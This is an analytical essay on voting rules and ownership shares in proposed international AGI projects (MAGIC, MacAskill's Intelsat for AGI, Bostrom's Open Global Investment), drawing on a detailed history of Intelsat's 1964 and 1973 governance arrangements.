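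In an ordinary consortium, a member that keeps losing votes can leave. A country unhappy with the bridge-power partnership could buy from an American company, use an open model or try to build its own. These options may be poor, but they give the majority some reason to compromise. A country that left MAGIC would have no other lawful supplier of new frontier systems, and the remaining members could cut off its supply of chips. A member's main protection would therefore be its vote, but nobody has said how much that vote would count.

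The voting rule could also decide whether a dangerous project continued. Suppose MAGIC's scientists disagree about a new design, and members with 40 per cent of the votes want to stop. The project would stop if continuing required a two-thirds majority, but would go on if stopping required one. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to stop unless it has proved a system safe, which suggests requiring the majority for continuing, but they don't say who would judge the proof. Miotti would allow development once "MAGIC researchers and world leaders" had compelling evidence. He doesn't specify how many leaders would have to agree or whether the researchers could refuse.

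The omission can be defended. If the danger is as great as Hausenloy and colleagues believe, a country might gain more from ending the race than it could lose through a bad voting rule, so a dispute over vote weights should not delay the moratorium. But this is mainly a reason to agree on the moratorium first, and a much weaker reason to give one body the sole right to build AGI before anyone has agreed how to control that body.

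### Whether later plans supply the rules

Miotti adds that signatories would meet at least once a year to review the treaty, share information about risks and discuss changes to the ceiling. The first country to impose a national limit and set up an emergency system would draft the treaty, so it would probably propose the first voting rule. Miotti promises "democratic oversight" but gives no vote weights, majorities or shares. On his timetable, most of the major AI powers would have signed within a year of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but no such treaty followed.

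In 2024 ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded and runs, published *A Narrow Path*, a broader plan in three phases. Countries would first pass laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures. In the last phase, humanity would develop the science needed for transformative AI under human control. The plan calls for countries to coordinate rather than for one to impose its approach on the rest, but its summary gives no rule for ownership, votes or the division of benefits.

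A treaty can state a voting rule briefly. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, has a draft treaty whose *Article III* gives each party one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year. The conference would set policy, adopt the budget and elect an executive council. MacAskill and Hadshar's objection about small countries would apply to equal votes, but a government could at least work out its position before it signed.

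### The obstacles that Ho and colleagues saw

Three months before the MAGIC paper, Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, examined several possible international bodies. These included a safety laboratory modelled on CERN and a body that would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. Most of the difficulties they found are relevant to MAGIC, although they did not assess it.

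A safety laboratory needs access to the best models, and companies might refuse because visiting researchers could copy the weights or learn how to reproduce the system. Ho and colleagues suggest that some research could use an API or older, less sensitive models. They also worry that the laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see new systems being developed. MAGIC would largely avoid this second problem because frontier development would move to where the researchers work. It would still need models to start from, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain how it would get them from the companies or whether it would pay.

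Distributing a powerful general-purpose model widely is risky because it can help a weapons programme as well as a hospital, and wide access makes theft and imitation easier. Ho and colleagues say it may be necessary to exclude states that are likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, which would conflict with MAGIC's promise that every nation could take part. Equal access could also produce very unequal benefits, because a country may gain little from a model if it lacks the education, infrastructure and local businesses to use it.

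Ho and colleagues make one suggestion about ownership, in a footnote on the safety laboratory. The laboratory would publish findings that matter for safety, while member states could collectively own its other commercially valuable innovations or license them cheaply, as an incentive to join. If they owned the innovations collectively, members would still have to agree on each country's share and on who could decide to sell a licence.

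## How shares and votes worked in the original Intelsat

The governments that founded Intelsat agreed on every member's percentage before they had a satellite in orbit, whereas MAGIC leaves the voting rule for later. Under Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964, a member's expected use of the system determined what it paid, how much it owned and how many votes it had. MacAskill's draft treaty for AGI copies much of this arrangement.

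### One percentage for cost, ownership and votes

The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the two agreements of 1964. The first was between governments. The second dealt with money and contracts, and each government could either sign it or choose a telecommunications body to sign instead. The Postmaster General signed for Britain. The Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company that Congress had set up in 1962, signed for the United States. Telecommunications carriers held half of Comsat's shares and the public held the rest.

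An annex lists 19 founding signatories with a percentage for each, called a quota. The signatories owned the satellites and the equipment that controlled them, in proportion to what each had contributed. They expected the system to cost $200 million, so each percentage point cost $2 million. Each point also carried one of the 100 votes on the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, which governed the project. A signatory with a quota below 1.5 per cent had to join with others to get a representative.

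The negotiators estimated each country's future use of Intelsat from its international telephone traffic. Forethought explains that they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which favoured the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States had a quota of 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4 per cent, France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each, and the Vatican 0.05 per cent. The Vatican's quota obliged it to pay about $100,000.

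If the system cost more than $200 million, members could refuse to pay the extra. Others could then pay it instead, and the quotas would change to match. A member that stopped investing therefore risked losing votes as well as ownership.

### How far the American share could fall

When a new member joined, it received a quota and everyone else's fell in proportion. The founders limited this dilution by capping newcomers' combined quotas at 17 per cent. In their study for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar report that the American share started at 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. These figures are inconsistent with the cap. If newcomers took the full 17 per cent, each founder would keep 83 per cent of its original quota, which would leave the United States with only 49.9 per cent (60.1 × 0.83).

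The treaty's annex gives the United States 61.0 per cent, and the listed shares add up to 100 only with that figure. The 60.1 figure probably has two digits swapped by mistake. The floor was therefore 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6 per cent.

| Signatories | Quota in 1964 | Quota if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
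| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The correction matters because the Committee took ordinary decisions by a simple majority of the votes cast. The United States could still win any such vote alone with 50.6 per cent, but the other members together could have defeated it if its share had been 49.9 per cent.

The cap was also generous for small countries. According to Doyle and Miller's *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), an internal American position paper, the Committee had admitted them with a share of 0.05 per cent each since early 1966, regardless of their use. A hundred such members would together have taken only five percentage points.

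### Why important decisions needed 12.5 or 8.5 more points

Under the treaty, fourteen kinds of decision needed more than a simple majority, including the type of satellite, the budget, the charges to users, contracts above $500,000, launches and the fee Comsat earned for managing the system. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points. The United States held 61.0, so these decisions needed at least 73.5.

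Because the United States needed 12.5 points from other signatories, it needed the support of at least one European signatory. The European governments bargained as a bloc, and the United States had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the talks as a counterweight. Those three had quotas of 3.75, 2.75 and 2.0, a total of 8.5, so even with the support of all three the United States was four points short.

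The Europeans could have used this power to stall the project. For some decisions, the requirement therefore fell to 8.5 points, the number held by Canada, Australia and Japan together, if the Committee had not agreed within 60 days. These decisions were the choice of satellites for the first global system and the budgets, contracts and launches needed to get the early system working. After 60 days, the United States could proceed on them without Europe, but it needed a European vote if any of the other three refused.

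Dilution weakened Europe's position because the founders' quotas fell while the two thresholds stayed fixed. Suppose newcomers from outside Europe had taken 4.4 per cent of the votes, far below their limit of 17 per cent, and all had representatives on the Committee. Canada, Australia and Japan would have kept about 8.1 points, giving them and the newcomers 12.5 together. With their support, the United States could have passed even the most important decisions without any European votes.

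Forethought says the floor above 50 per cent gave the United States a guaranteed veto. This is true of ordinary decisions. On the fourteen important ones, the United States would have kept its veto even with a share somewhat below 50 per cent, because the others needed 12.5 points more than it had to act without it. If the American share had fallen to 45 per cent, the others would have had 55 and needed 57.5. The United States would have lost its veto only at 43.75 per cent or below.

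### What the unanimous decisions do and don't tell us

Forethought reports that most decisions under the interim agreements were unanimous. The treaty encouraged this by requiring the Committee to try for unanimity and to vote only if that failed.

The Committee's record of agreement is consistent with the thresholds mattering a great deal or hardly at all. If they mattered, a European representative who knew that the Americans could win after 60 days had a reason to settle early for a small concession, and an American representative who needed four more points had a reason to offer one. Both would then vote for the compromise. It is also possible that most of the Committee's business was routine and nobody objected. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know which proposals the Americans changed or dropped before a vote. Agreement on satellite contracts is also weak evidence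 of how the rule would work if one member stood to lose something vital.

### What members received

The main benefit was the satellite service. Members could build and own earth stations, the ground equipment that sent and received signals, if the Committee approved them. The Committee tried to give each station the satellite capacity it asked for, taking quotas into account.

Signatories also earned a return on their capital. User charges covered running costs, repayment of the original investment and "adequate compensation for use of capital". The repayment and compensation went to the signatories in proportion to their quotas. If these two parts came to $40 million in a year, a signatory with 3 per cent of the quotas and 3 per cent of the use would pay $1.2 million towards them and get the same amount back. If it accounted for 4 per cent of the use, it would pay $1.6 million and still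 get $1.2 million back.

As long as each member's quota roughly matched its share of use, members could gain little from one another by raising prices, because each would mostly be paying itself. The treaty even let members keep the money they would have paid themselves, rather than send it to Comsat and wait to get it back.

A quota did not guarantee a country's firms a share of the contracts. Comsat and the Committee had to look for the best equipment at the best price. They had to try to spread the work among member countries in proportion to quotas only if bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. A European government could therefore pay for 6 per cent of the system and its own firms could get none of the work if their bids were worse.

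The agreement also restricted the use of technical information. Under the text in the UK Treaty Series, members could use inventions and data that came directly out of Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat's own satellite system. Rockets were excluded. A French company could use the information to compete for the contract to build Intelsat's next satellite, but the agreement gave it no right to build a rival system with it. Forethought describes the benefit more broadly, as free access to all inventions and technical data.

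The preamble promised access to all states, including those that chose not to invest. The 1973 agreement later required the same charge for all applicants for a given type of use. A country that did not invest had no votes, no return on capital and none of the small advantage in contracts, but it could still make calls by satellite.

### Early control in exchange for later concessions

The United States could have built the system alone. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the agreements existed, and the Europeans, who had considered threatening to build a rival, realised that they lacked the technology. They expected to catch up, so they accepted American control at the start in return for a commitment to negotiate permanent terms later.

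Forethought argues that this suited the American government because the first few decisions mattered most, and the satellites would be in orbit before other members gained more votes. The telephone company AT&T would probably have built a network of medium-altitude satellites, mainly for the profitable traffic between rich countries. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler ground stations. Such satellites could reach developing countries, where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. The government also wanted a quick success in space and hoped to start before new transatlantic cables took the traffic.

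The treaty aimed to have permanent terms in force by 1 January 1970. It required the Committee to report by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months. But the interim agreement lasted until new terms replaced it, so delay favoured the member that already had control. The permanent terms came into force only in February 1973, more than three years after the system had reached global coverage.

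American officials knew before the conference opened in February 1969 that they would have to make concessions. Doyle and Miller thought the United States could not get a permanent veto, because the Europeans and probably others would object too strongly. They suggested asking, in return for giving it up, that Comsat remain the manager for a set number of years. They also preferred a rule that one or two members could not block a decision over a cut in American votes, since the United States could almost always find two allies. They were happy to give each country one vote in an assembly, provided the assembly had little power.

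### The permanent agreement of 1973

The permanent agreement, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), divided authority among three bodies:

| Body | Who sat on it | Votes | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One each | Long-term policy and amendments to the treaty |
| Meeting of Signatories | Governments or their telecommunications bodies | One each | General rules on charges, capacity and earth stations |
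| Board of Governors | About 20 representatives of larger investors and groups, plus up to five for regional groups of small ones | By use, up to 40 per cent | Budgets, contracts, design and operation |

Substantive decisions in the first two bodies needed the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting. The treaty gives each signatory one vote in the Meeting of Signatories, although Forethought describes those votes as weighted by use. The Assembly was officially the principal organ, but on general policy it could only state views and make recommendations to the other bodies, which had to consider them but did not have to follow them. Small countries had equal votes mainly in the bodies with the least control over the satellites, much as Doyle and Miller had hoped.

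The Board ran the system, and no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of its votes. The United States had offered a limit of 50 per cent in 1968. The Board shared any votes above 40 per cent equally among the other governors. If one signatory had 50 per cent of the relevant use and there were 19 other governors, each would gain about half a percentage point. That would increase the vote of a governor with 1 per cent by about half, but the vote of one with 10 per cent by only about a twentieth.

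If the Board failed to agree unanimously, it could pass an important decision in two ways. Either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes could approve it, or all but three governors could, however many votes they held. The United States had 40 per cent of the votes, so it could block the first route by itself. On a board of 20, however, the second route allowed 17 governors to overrule the United States and two allies, so it needed three allies to block a decision. It also needed at least three allies to pass one by the first route, because that required four governors.

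This was very close to the European group's demand in October 1968 that the two or three largest investors be unable to impose or block a decision through their weighted votes. Comsat got a contract to manage the technical work for six more years. The result resembles the exchange Doyle and Miller had suggested, although their paper alone can't show that the negotiators struck that exact bargain.

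Intelsat itself now owned the satellites, and each signatory's investment share followed its measured use. The *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) give the example of a member with a 3 per cent quota and 4 per cent of use, which would have to buy the extra percentage point. An early investor therefore could not keep a large stake while others came to use the system more. The 40 per cent limit applied only to votes, so a signatory could own a larger share of Intelsat than its share of the votes.

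### Competition and privatisation

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. Domestic satellites began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional systems followed in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic in the 1990s. The voting rules gave members little power to stop one another from setting up separate systems, because the Assembly could respond only with a recommendation.

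Private companies in the United States, Intelsat's largest member, posed the challenge that proved hardest to contain. They began seeking permission to compete with Intelsat in March 1983, according to Cowhey and Aronson's *The Great Satellite Shootout*. Orion, the small firm that led them, had no satellites and no known customers. President Reagan allowed competition in 1984.

Competition then made equal prices harder to defend. When Intelsat cut its charges to keep customers in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it could have charged much more. Rich countries lost interest in supporting the system, and the end of the Cold War gave the United States less reason to win over developing countries with satellite services. Galloway (1996) called Intelsat, which by then had 139 member states, a great success but said it had to restructure. The US Senate took a harder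 line in its report on the privatisation bill, arguing that no company in a mature market should have an intergovernmental structure with special privileges and immunities.

Intelsat became a private company in 2001. An intergovernmental organisation, now called ITSO, remained to oversee its public-service commitments under a contract with the company. Communications Daily's *SES/Intelsat Deal Sees Suggestions of C-Band Conditions* (2024) reported that the satellite operator SES planned to buy Intelsat for $3.1 billion. One of the questions before ITSO (2026) is how to make sure the company keeps funding the organisation.

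## Intelsat for AGI: 52 per cent for the United States

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought is modelled on the Intelsat of 1964, in which the United States had a majority of the votes, rather than that of 1973, in which no governor could cast more than 40 per cent. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and, because votes are allocated by equity, could take most decisions alone. Nine kinds of major decision would need wider agreement, but it is uncertain how wide, because the main proposal and the draft treaty in its appendix give different rules.

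### The nine founders

Five of the founders would be the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. MacAskill chose them because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips, which gives them bargaining power over anyone who wants to build AGI. He would like a small group of democracies to form a coalition before approaching the United States, because together they would get better terms and could better check American power afterwards.

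The 2026 proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, although Taiwan would seem to have the best claim to a place. MacAskill and Hadshar, in their Intelsat study for Forethought, described the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML as currently irreplaceable. Taiwan could buy shares later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a discount in return for chip factories.

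MacAskill presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, but China could also buy shares later. It would therefore get a concession over Taiwan and the right to buy a minority stake in a project that the United States largely controlled. The draft treaty also invites the European Union, although Germany and the Netherlands would already be founders. It has no rule on whether the EU and its member states could all vote.

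### Who would hold the shares

| Holder | Equity (%) | Would it pay? | Would it vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 | Apparently not | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23 | Yes, in stages | Countries only |

The proposal gives "other founding members" 15 per cent, which the eight must share, since 15 per cent each would bring the total to 205 per cent. They would average just under 1.9 per cent each, but MacAskill does not say how they would divide it. Only countries that supply more than 1 per cent of the investment get a seat on the board of governors. If the eight divided their share in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have roughly 0.2 per cent and no seat.

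Half of the reserved 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. The equal division would favour very small states, and the division by population would favour India and China if they were in good standing.

Companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent. MacAskill includes companies to raise more capital and make the plan easier for the private sector to accept. He gives them no votes because he thinks governments would then see the project as more legitimate. The treaty text is a little inconsistent, since it invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members but then lets companies and individuals in general buy equity.

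Nobody can say yet what a percentage point would cost. The founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and later sales would help to finance successive training runs, each perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. If the holders of the 90 paid-for points shared that cost, each point would cost about $11 billion and the United States would pay $578 billion. The bridge-power blueprint's method, extended to 2030, puts the leading run at only about $38 billion. If the project's run cost three times as much, each point would cost $1.3 billion.

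MacAskill wants the larger training runs so that the project is far enough ahead to slow down at crucial moments. He is willing to have AGI arrive sooner as a result, because he expects much more safety work to get done once AI systems can do research, and he wants the developers to have time to use those systems.

### What members would give up and receive

Members would agree not to compete with the project, but Forethought published three versions of this commitment. In the summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. In the detailed table, the ban covers only frontier models for AI research and development. Under the draft treaty, the project may permit a training run above the 10^27 limit if it can verify that the model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The treaty version is consistent with a note in the same Forethought series, which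 argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities and encourage useful ones such as forecasting.

At the chip prices used earlier for Grok 4, a run of 10^27 operations would cost about $1.4 billion. In the bridge-power blueprint, the leading runs pass that cost in 2027. The limit would therefore soon affect the largest companies but not most other developers. The project could change the limit as algorithms improve. The list of major decisions includes neither changing the limit nor approving an outside run, so the United States could apparently use its own votes alone to lower the limit for everyone else or to let an American company exceed it.

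In return, member countries would get profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips (the H100 or better). A country would be in good standing if it had kept to the training limit and refrained from cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Besides their dividend and paid access to some models, countries in good standing would get the right to trade in products that AI develops. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty and to give outsiders "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", a phrase MacAskill does not define. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

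Only members have the right to buy chips. So a non-member country could follow every rule and receive its dividend, but still be unable to buy the hardware it needed to run a large model itself. Its access would depend on the project continuing to sell it a service.

The project would own the intellectual property in its work, including the finished models. One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would develop the models under contract. Members would own the models only indirectly, through their shares, and MacAskill's draft gives them no right to technical data or to a full copy of the weights. Intelsat's 1964 members could at least use its inventions for free when working on its satellites. The draft also has no rule for what happens to a member's shares if it withdraws, or to the models if the project closes.

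### The decisions that need two thirds

In the draft treaty, Forethought lists nine kinds of major decision:

- which laboratory gets the contract to develop AGI
- what limits to place on the AI's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave (for example, it should not be loyal to one country or person)
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to pass intellectual property, and the right to profit from it, to private companies
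- whether to exclude an applicant that is willing to invest and obey the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

The project would also need a supermajority to adopt its responsible scaling policy, which would govern how development proceeds as models become more capable. A simple majority would decide everything else, presumably including the budget, the size of each training run, the price of access and how much profit to pay out.

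The list includes most of the choices that would be hardest to reverse, but it omits military use. A vote on when to deploy a model might cover military use. It might also give a founder a say in when the model entered service but none in whether the American armed forces could later use it.

As with MAGIC, the result of a failed vote matters a great deal. A model's weights stay secret if a vote to release them fails, but an applicant joins if a vote to exclude it fails, so a bare American majority could not keep China out. There is no obvious default for votes on good standing. The draft does not settle, for example, whether a country keeps its benefits when 60 per cent of the votes are for declaring it in breach.

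Enforcement should worry the other founders most. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States can block any major decision, including one to enforce the treaty against itself.

### When the United States would have two thirds by itself

Two thirds of the votes could mean several things. MacAskill's treaty makes vote share proportional to equity, but some equity has no votes and some may remain unsold for years. If all 100 points vote, the United States needs another 14.7. It and the other founders hold 67 together, just over the threshold. The American percentage is higher if only voting shares that somebody already owns are part of the total:

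| Which shares vote | Points that vote | United States (%) | All nine founders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0 | 67.0 |
| All but the reserved 10 | 90 | 57.8 | 74.4 |
| All but 22 points, whoever holds them | 78 | 66.7 | 85.9 |
| Founders' shares and the reserved 10 | 77 | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6 | 100.0 |

The last two rows describe the project before it has sold any of the 23 points, and would also describe it years later if companies had bought them all. Once 22 points carry no vote, the United States has two thirds of the votes by itself, because 52 is exactly two thirds of the remaining 78.

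The reserved shares probably don't carry votes. The treaty mentions influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership, and countries that received shares without investing would get no seat on the board. But the voting clause makes an exception only for companies, so a country in good standing could argue that its shares carry votes like any other country's.

If the reserved shares have no votes, the United States keeps its two thirds until other countries have bought more than 11 of the 23 points. Companies could prevent that by buying 12, leaving only 11 for countries. The profits from a monopoly on AGI would be reason enough to buy, even without a political motive. The companies that the treaty invites to join, those worth more than $1 trillion, are mostly American.

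The draft also does not specify who decides when to sell each batch of shares. If this is an ordinary decision, the United States could make it alone, and any delay would keep its percentage of the votes high. This would be true even if Washington had an innocent reason to wait, such as getting a better price after a successful training run.

On a different reading, the unsold and reserved shares count towards the total of 100 but nobody can vote them. The founders would then start with 67 votes between them, and a major decision would need 66.7, so any founder with more than a third of a vote could block it. The same treaty could therefore let the United States decide everything by itself or give nearly every founder a veto, and one more sentence in the draft would settle which.

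### The founders' consent and the missing clause

MacAskill's main proposal has a second safeguard that deals with most of this problem. Two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, must also agree to a major decision. The United States would then need the support of five other founders however many votes it had. Any four founders could block a decision, including the four countries from the chip supply chain acting together. New Zealand's consent would count as much as Germany's, even if New Zealand owned a twentieth as many shares.

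The draft treaty omits this safeguard and requires only two thirds of the vote share. This is probably an accident, since MacAskill states the founders' rule twice in the main text and presents the treaty as a more detailed version of the same plan. But governments would sign the treaty, not the main text. Under the treaty as written, if the United States held two thirds of the votes, it could alone choose the contractor, deploy and release models, and remove a country from the list of those in good standing. It could also amend the treaty, including the rule that amendments need two thirds of the vote.

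Existing organisations often use a double test for changes of this kind. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives several examples, though it is a rough note and much of its information comes from conversations with language models. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, needs the support of three fifths of its members and 85 per cent of the voting power to amend its rules. In Intelsat for AGI, an 85 per cent threshold would stop the United States from making such changes alone even without the founders' rule, because its share never exceeds 77.6 per cent in the table above.

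The same overview finds that organisations usually keep their strictest voting rules for money, security and amendments. NATO requires unanimity. So does ITER, the international fusion project, for setting its budget, choosing its Director-General and admitting new members, although the EU has 45 per cent of the votes and no other member has more than about 10. By comparison, two thirds is a low threshold for releasing the weights of an AGI. A unanimity rule would let one small founder hold up the whole project, which is a serious problem if a rival is close behind. It is less of a problem in a vote on releasing the weights, because nobody can take them back afterwards.

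All these terms are interim, and permanent ones are due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that people will design a better permanent institution after thinking about it for longer, with help from AGI. The draft treaty does not explain how the parties would adopt the permanent terms or what would happen if they missed the deadline. If the interim rules continued, the United States would benefit from delay, as it did in the original Intelsat. In 1964 the Europeans expected to catch up, but MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge in their Intelsat study for Forethought that America's lead in AI might grow, which would make the United States less willing to give up influence later.

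### The case for an American majority

MacAskill's main argument for the 52 per cent is that the realistic alternative is worse for other countries. The United States already dominates AI, and without a joint project he expects it to dominate AGI too, through its companies, its government or a partnership between them. Allies would get a say in nine kinds of decision only by joining. On this view, it makes little sense to compare the American share with an ideal one that nobody can offer.

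Recent events give this premise some support. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) describes how the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, because of domestic cybersecurity concerns. Allies lost access too, and in Leicht's view the administration had not seriously considered the effect on them. It isn't clear that Intelsat for AGI would have protected them. Its list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not withdrawing one, so the United States might still be able to cut everyone off by a simple majority. Leicht instead argues that if frontier AI matters this much and America is this volatile, a country that wants real sovereignty must itself compete at the frontier.

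An American majority also allows quick decisions. The project would be developing AGI under time pressure, and MacAskill worries about bureaucracy and falling behind competitors. If all votes were cast, the United States would need only 50 per cent to avoid being outvoted, but it would then need the support of at least one partner, even one as small as New Zealand, for each ordinary decision. The extra two points let it make these decisions alone. The United States might give them up if it cared mostly about its veto, but not if it feared delay.

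In their Forethought note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar give further reasons for restricting the founders to democracies. Moving from a single ruler to governments representing a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million. Going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. If what matters is moral diversity, meaning the range of values with some influence over the future, most of the gain comes from avoiding autocracy. They add that even a global democracy would leave out most of the beings who matter morally, because these are animals, digital minds and people not yet born.

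The sums are correct, but head counts are a poor measure of diversity. Nine rich countries, five of them with close historical and cultural ties, probably differ less from one another than nine countries chosen at random. Moral traditions with hundreds of millions of followers would be barely represented among the founders.

The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a project. This is some evidence that a worldwide electorate would be more tolerant of authoritarian rule than one drawn from those countries. But approving of a strong leader at home is different from wanting a foreign one in charge of AGI, and in Intelsat for AGI governments vote, not the public.

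MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he is not happy about it. Its nine countries have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. He thinks the arrangement may nevertheless be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control, assuming that a project needs the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence than this. The first assumption is hard to dispute at present, but the second is a guess about a negotiation that hasn't begun, and the defence of the 52 per cent figure depends entirely on it.

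Forethought's overview of voting structures suggests that Western allies might accept such small shares of the vote as founders. Britain joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 3 per cent of the votes and the Netherlands with about 1 per cent. The overview warns, however, that governments may tolerate weighted votes only in lending institutions, or only where members pay in a lot of money. Developing countries have resisted weighted votes more often. The overview also says, tentatively, that the International Seabed Authority refused to adopt weighted voting in 1994 and lost the United States as a member as a result. Intelsat for AGI could face the reverse problem, in which the United States is satisfied but most other countries are unwilling to join as anything more than countries in good standing.

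### What readers objected to

On the online forum LessWrong, where Forethought also posted the proposal, one reader called it a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes. The reader argued that the United States could make ordinary decisions against everyone else's wishes, and that the Five Eyes countries could do the same with major decisions because they held 67 per cent. The reader is right about ordinary decisions, but the 67 per cent is the combined share of all nine founders. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 points equally, the Five Eyes would hold 59.5 per cent. They would also be one country short under the founders' rule.

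The objection is much stronger against the treaty text. Without the founders' rule, the Five Eyes would hold two thirds of the votes once 10.75 percentage points of the shares carried no vote, and the reserved shares could account for ten of those points.

The same reader doubted that anyone else would sign. They said China would want more say, Europe had become wary of the United States over Greenland, and countries that America had bombed or whose governments it had overthrown were unlikely to welcome its majority. The reader, who is not a citizen of any Five Eyes country, saw no reason to be happy about being ruled by governments they could not vote for, and preferred that people collaborate as equals across borders. MacAskill's argument about alternatives gives foreign governments a reason to join, but it offers less to their citizens, who have no vote either way and may not benefit from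 the dividend unless their governments pass it on.

Another reader asked about the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the reader thought failed because the race had already started. Intelsat for AGI is less exposed to this failure because it could begin without the consent of America's main rival, but that rival could then keep racing. MacAskill lists a lower chance of including China, and so a risk of racing or conflict, among the disadvantages of Intelsat for AGI compared with a project led by the United Nations.

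MacAskill named concentration of power as a drawback of the joint project compared with well-regulated private companies. One commenter thought he was too worried about this. The commenter replied that one company might well pull ahead of the others anyway, and that even several leading companies might all have American chief executives with similar opinions, whereas the heads of several governments would be less of a clique. This comparison favours the joint project if six founders must agree, but if the United States can reach two thirds of the vote alone, the other heads of government would mainly advise.

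A reader of the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggested that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, could host the project. All nine founding countries are members, but the OECD takes decisions by unanimity. The project would need an exemption from this rule to give the United States the control that MacAskill thinks it would insist on.

A reader of the earlier Intelsat study objected that it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology spreading among the members of a multilateral project, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable. A reply on the discussion page for the Forethought study, apparently from Hadshar, said that some spread might be good because it reduces the concentration of power. To limit further spread, the project could restrict its membership, demand strong security from its contractors and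 share less technical information than the original Intelsat did, for instance by giving founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. The reply also credits MacAskill with the point that countries inside the project would have less reason to build frontier models of their own and perhaps release them openly. These measures make the project safer by giving members less access to the technology, so members would have to rely more on their votes and dividends.

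## Open Global Investment: shares in companies, no votes for states

Under Bostrom's alternative, companies would develop AGI, as they do now, and a government that wanted profits or a vote would buy shares like any other investor. The model needs no treaty or founding members. Unlike in Intelsat for AGI, countries would not vote as countries, so a Canadian pension fund and the government of Kenya would have equal rights if they owned the same shares. Bostrom isn't strongly committed to the model but wrote it up so that people could compare it with proposals for entirely new institutions.

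### What investors could buy

The model has two versions. In one, several AGI companies compete, much as they do today. In the other, a single "AGI Corp" leads, and the host government, probably American, helps it stay ahead. The government might subsidise the company, restrict its rivals' access to advanced chips and let it buy those rivals despite antitrust law. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions. Competition would speed progress and keep prices down, but a company with no close rival could pause to test its safeguards.

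AGI Corp's shares would trade publicly. Individuals, pension funds and governments anywhere, including rival powers, could buy them, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Bostrom would also like charities that exist to benefit humanity to own a significant portion. OpenAI's nonprofit is a partial example. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit has an equity stake in the company, which it will use to fund philanthropy.

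Votes could be much harder to get than profits. In Bostrom's example, anyone can buy the lowest class of share, but the classes with more votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The United States could offer those shares to countries that help it restrict chip exports to its rivals. Founders might receive shares with 1,000 votes each. If they held 10,001 of these and the public held 10 million one-vote shares, the founders would own about 0.1 per cent of the company but could outvote everyone else. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be widely spread too, but his model does not require this.

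He also wants stronger corporate governance than large companies normally have. The board might meet more often and have its own oversight staff. The company could be a public benefit corporation, a Delaware legal form that gives directors more freedom to put a public purpose ahead of profit. If AI progressed very quickly, new regulations would arrive too late, so officials might meet the company's leaders regularly or work inside it.

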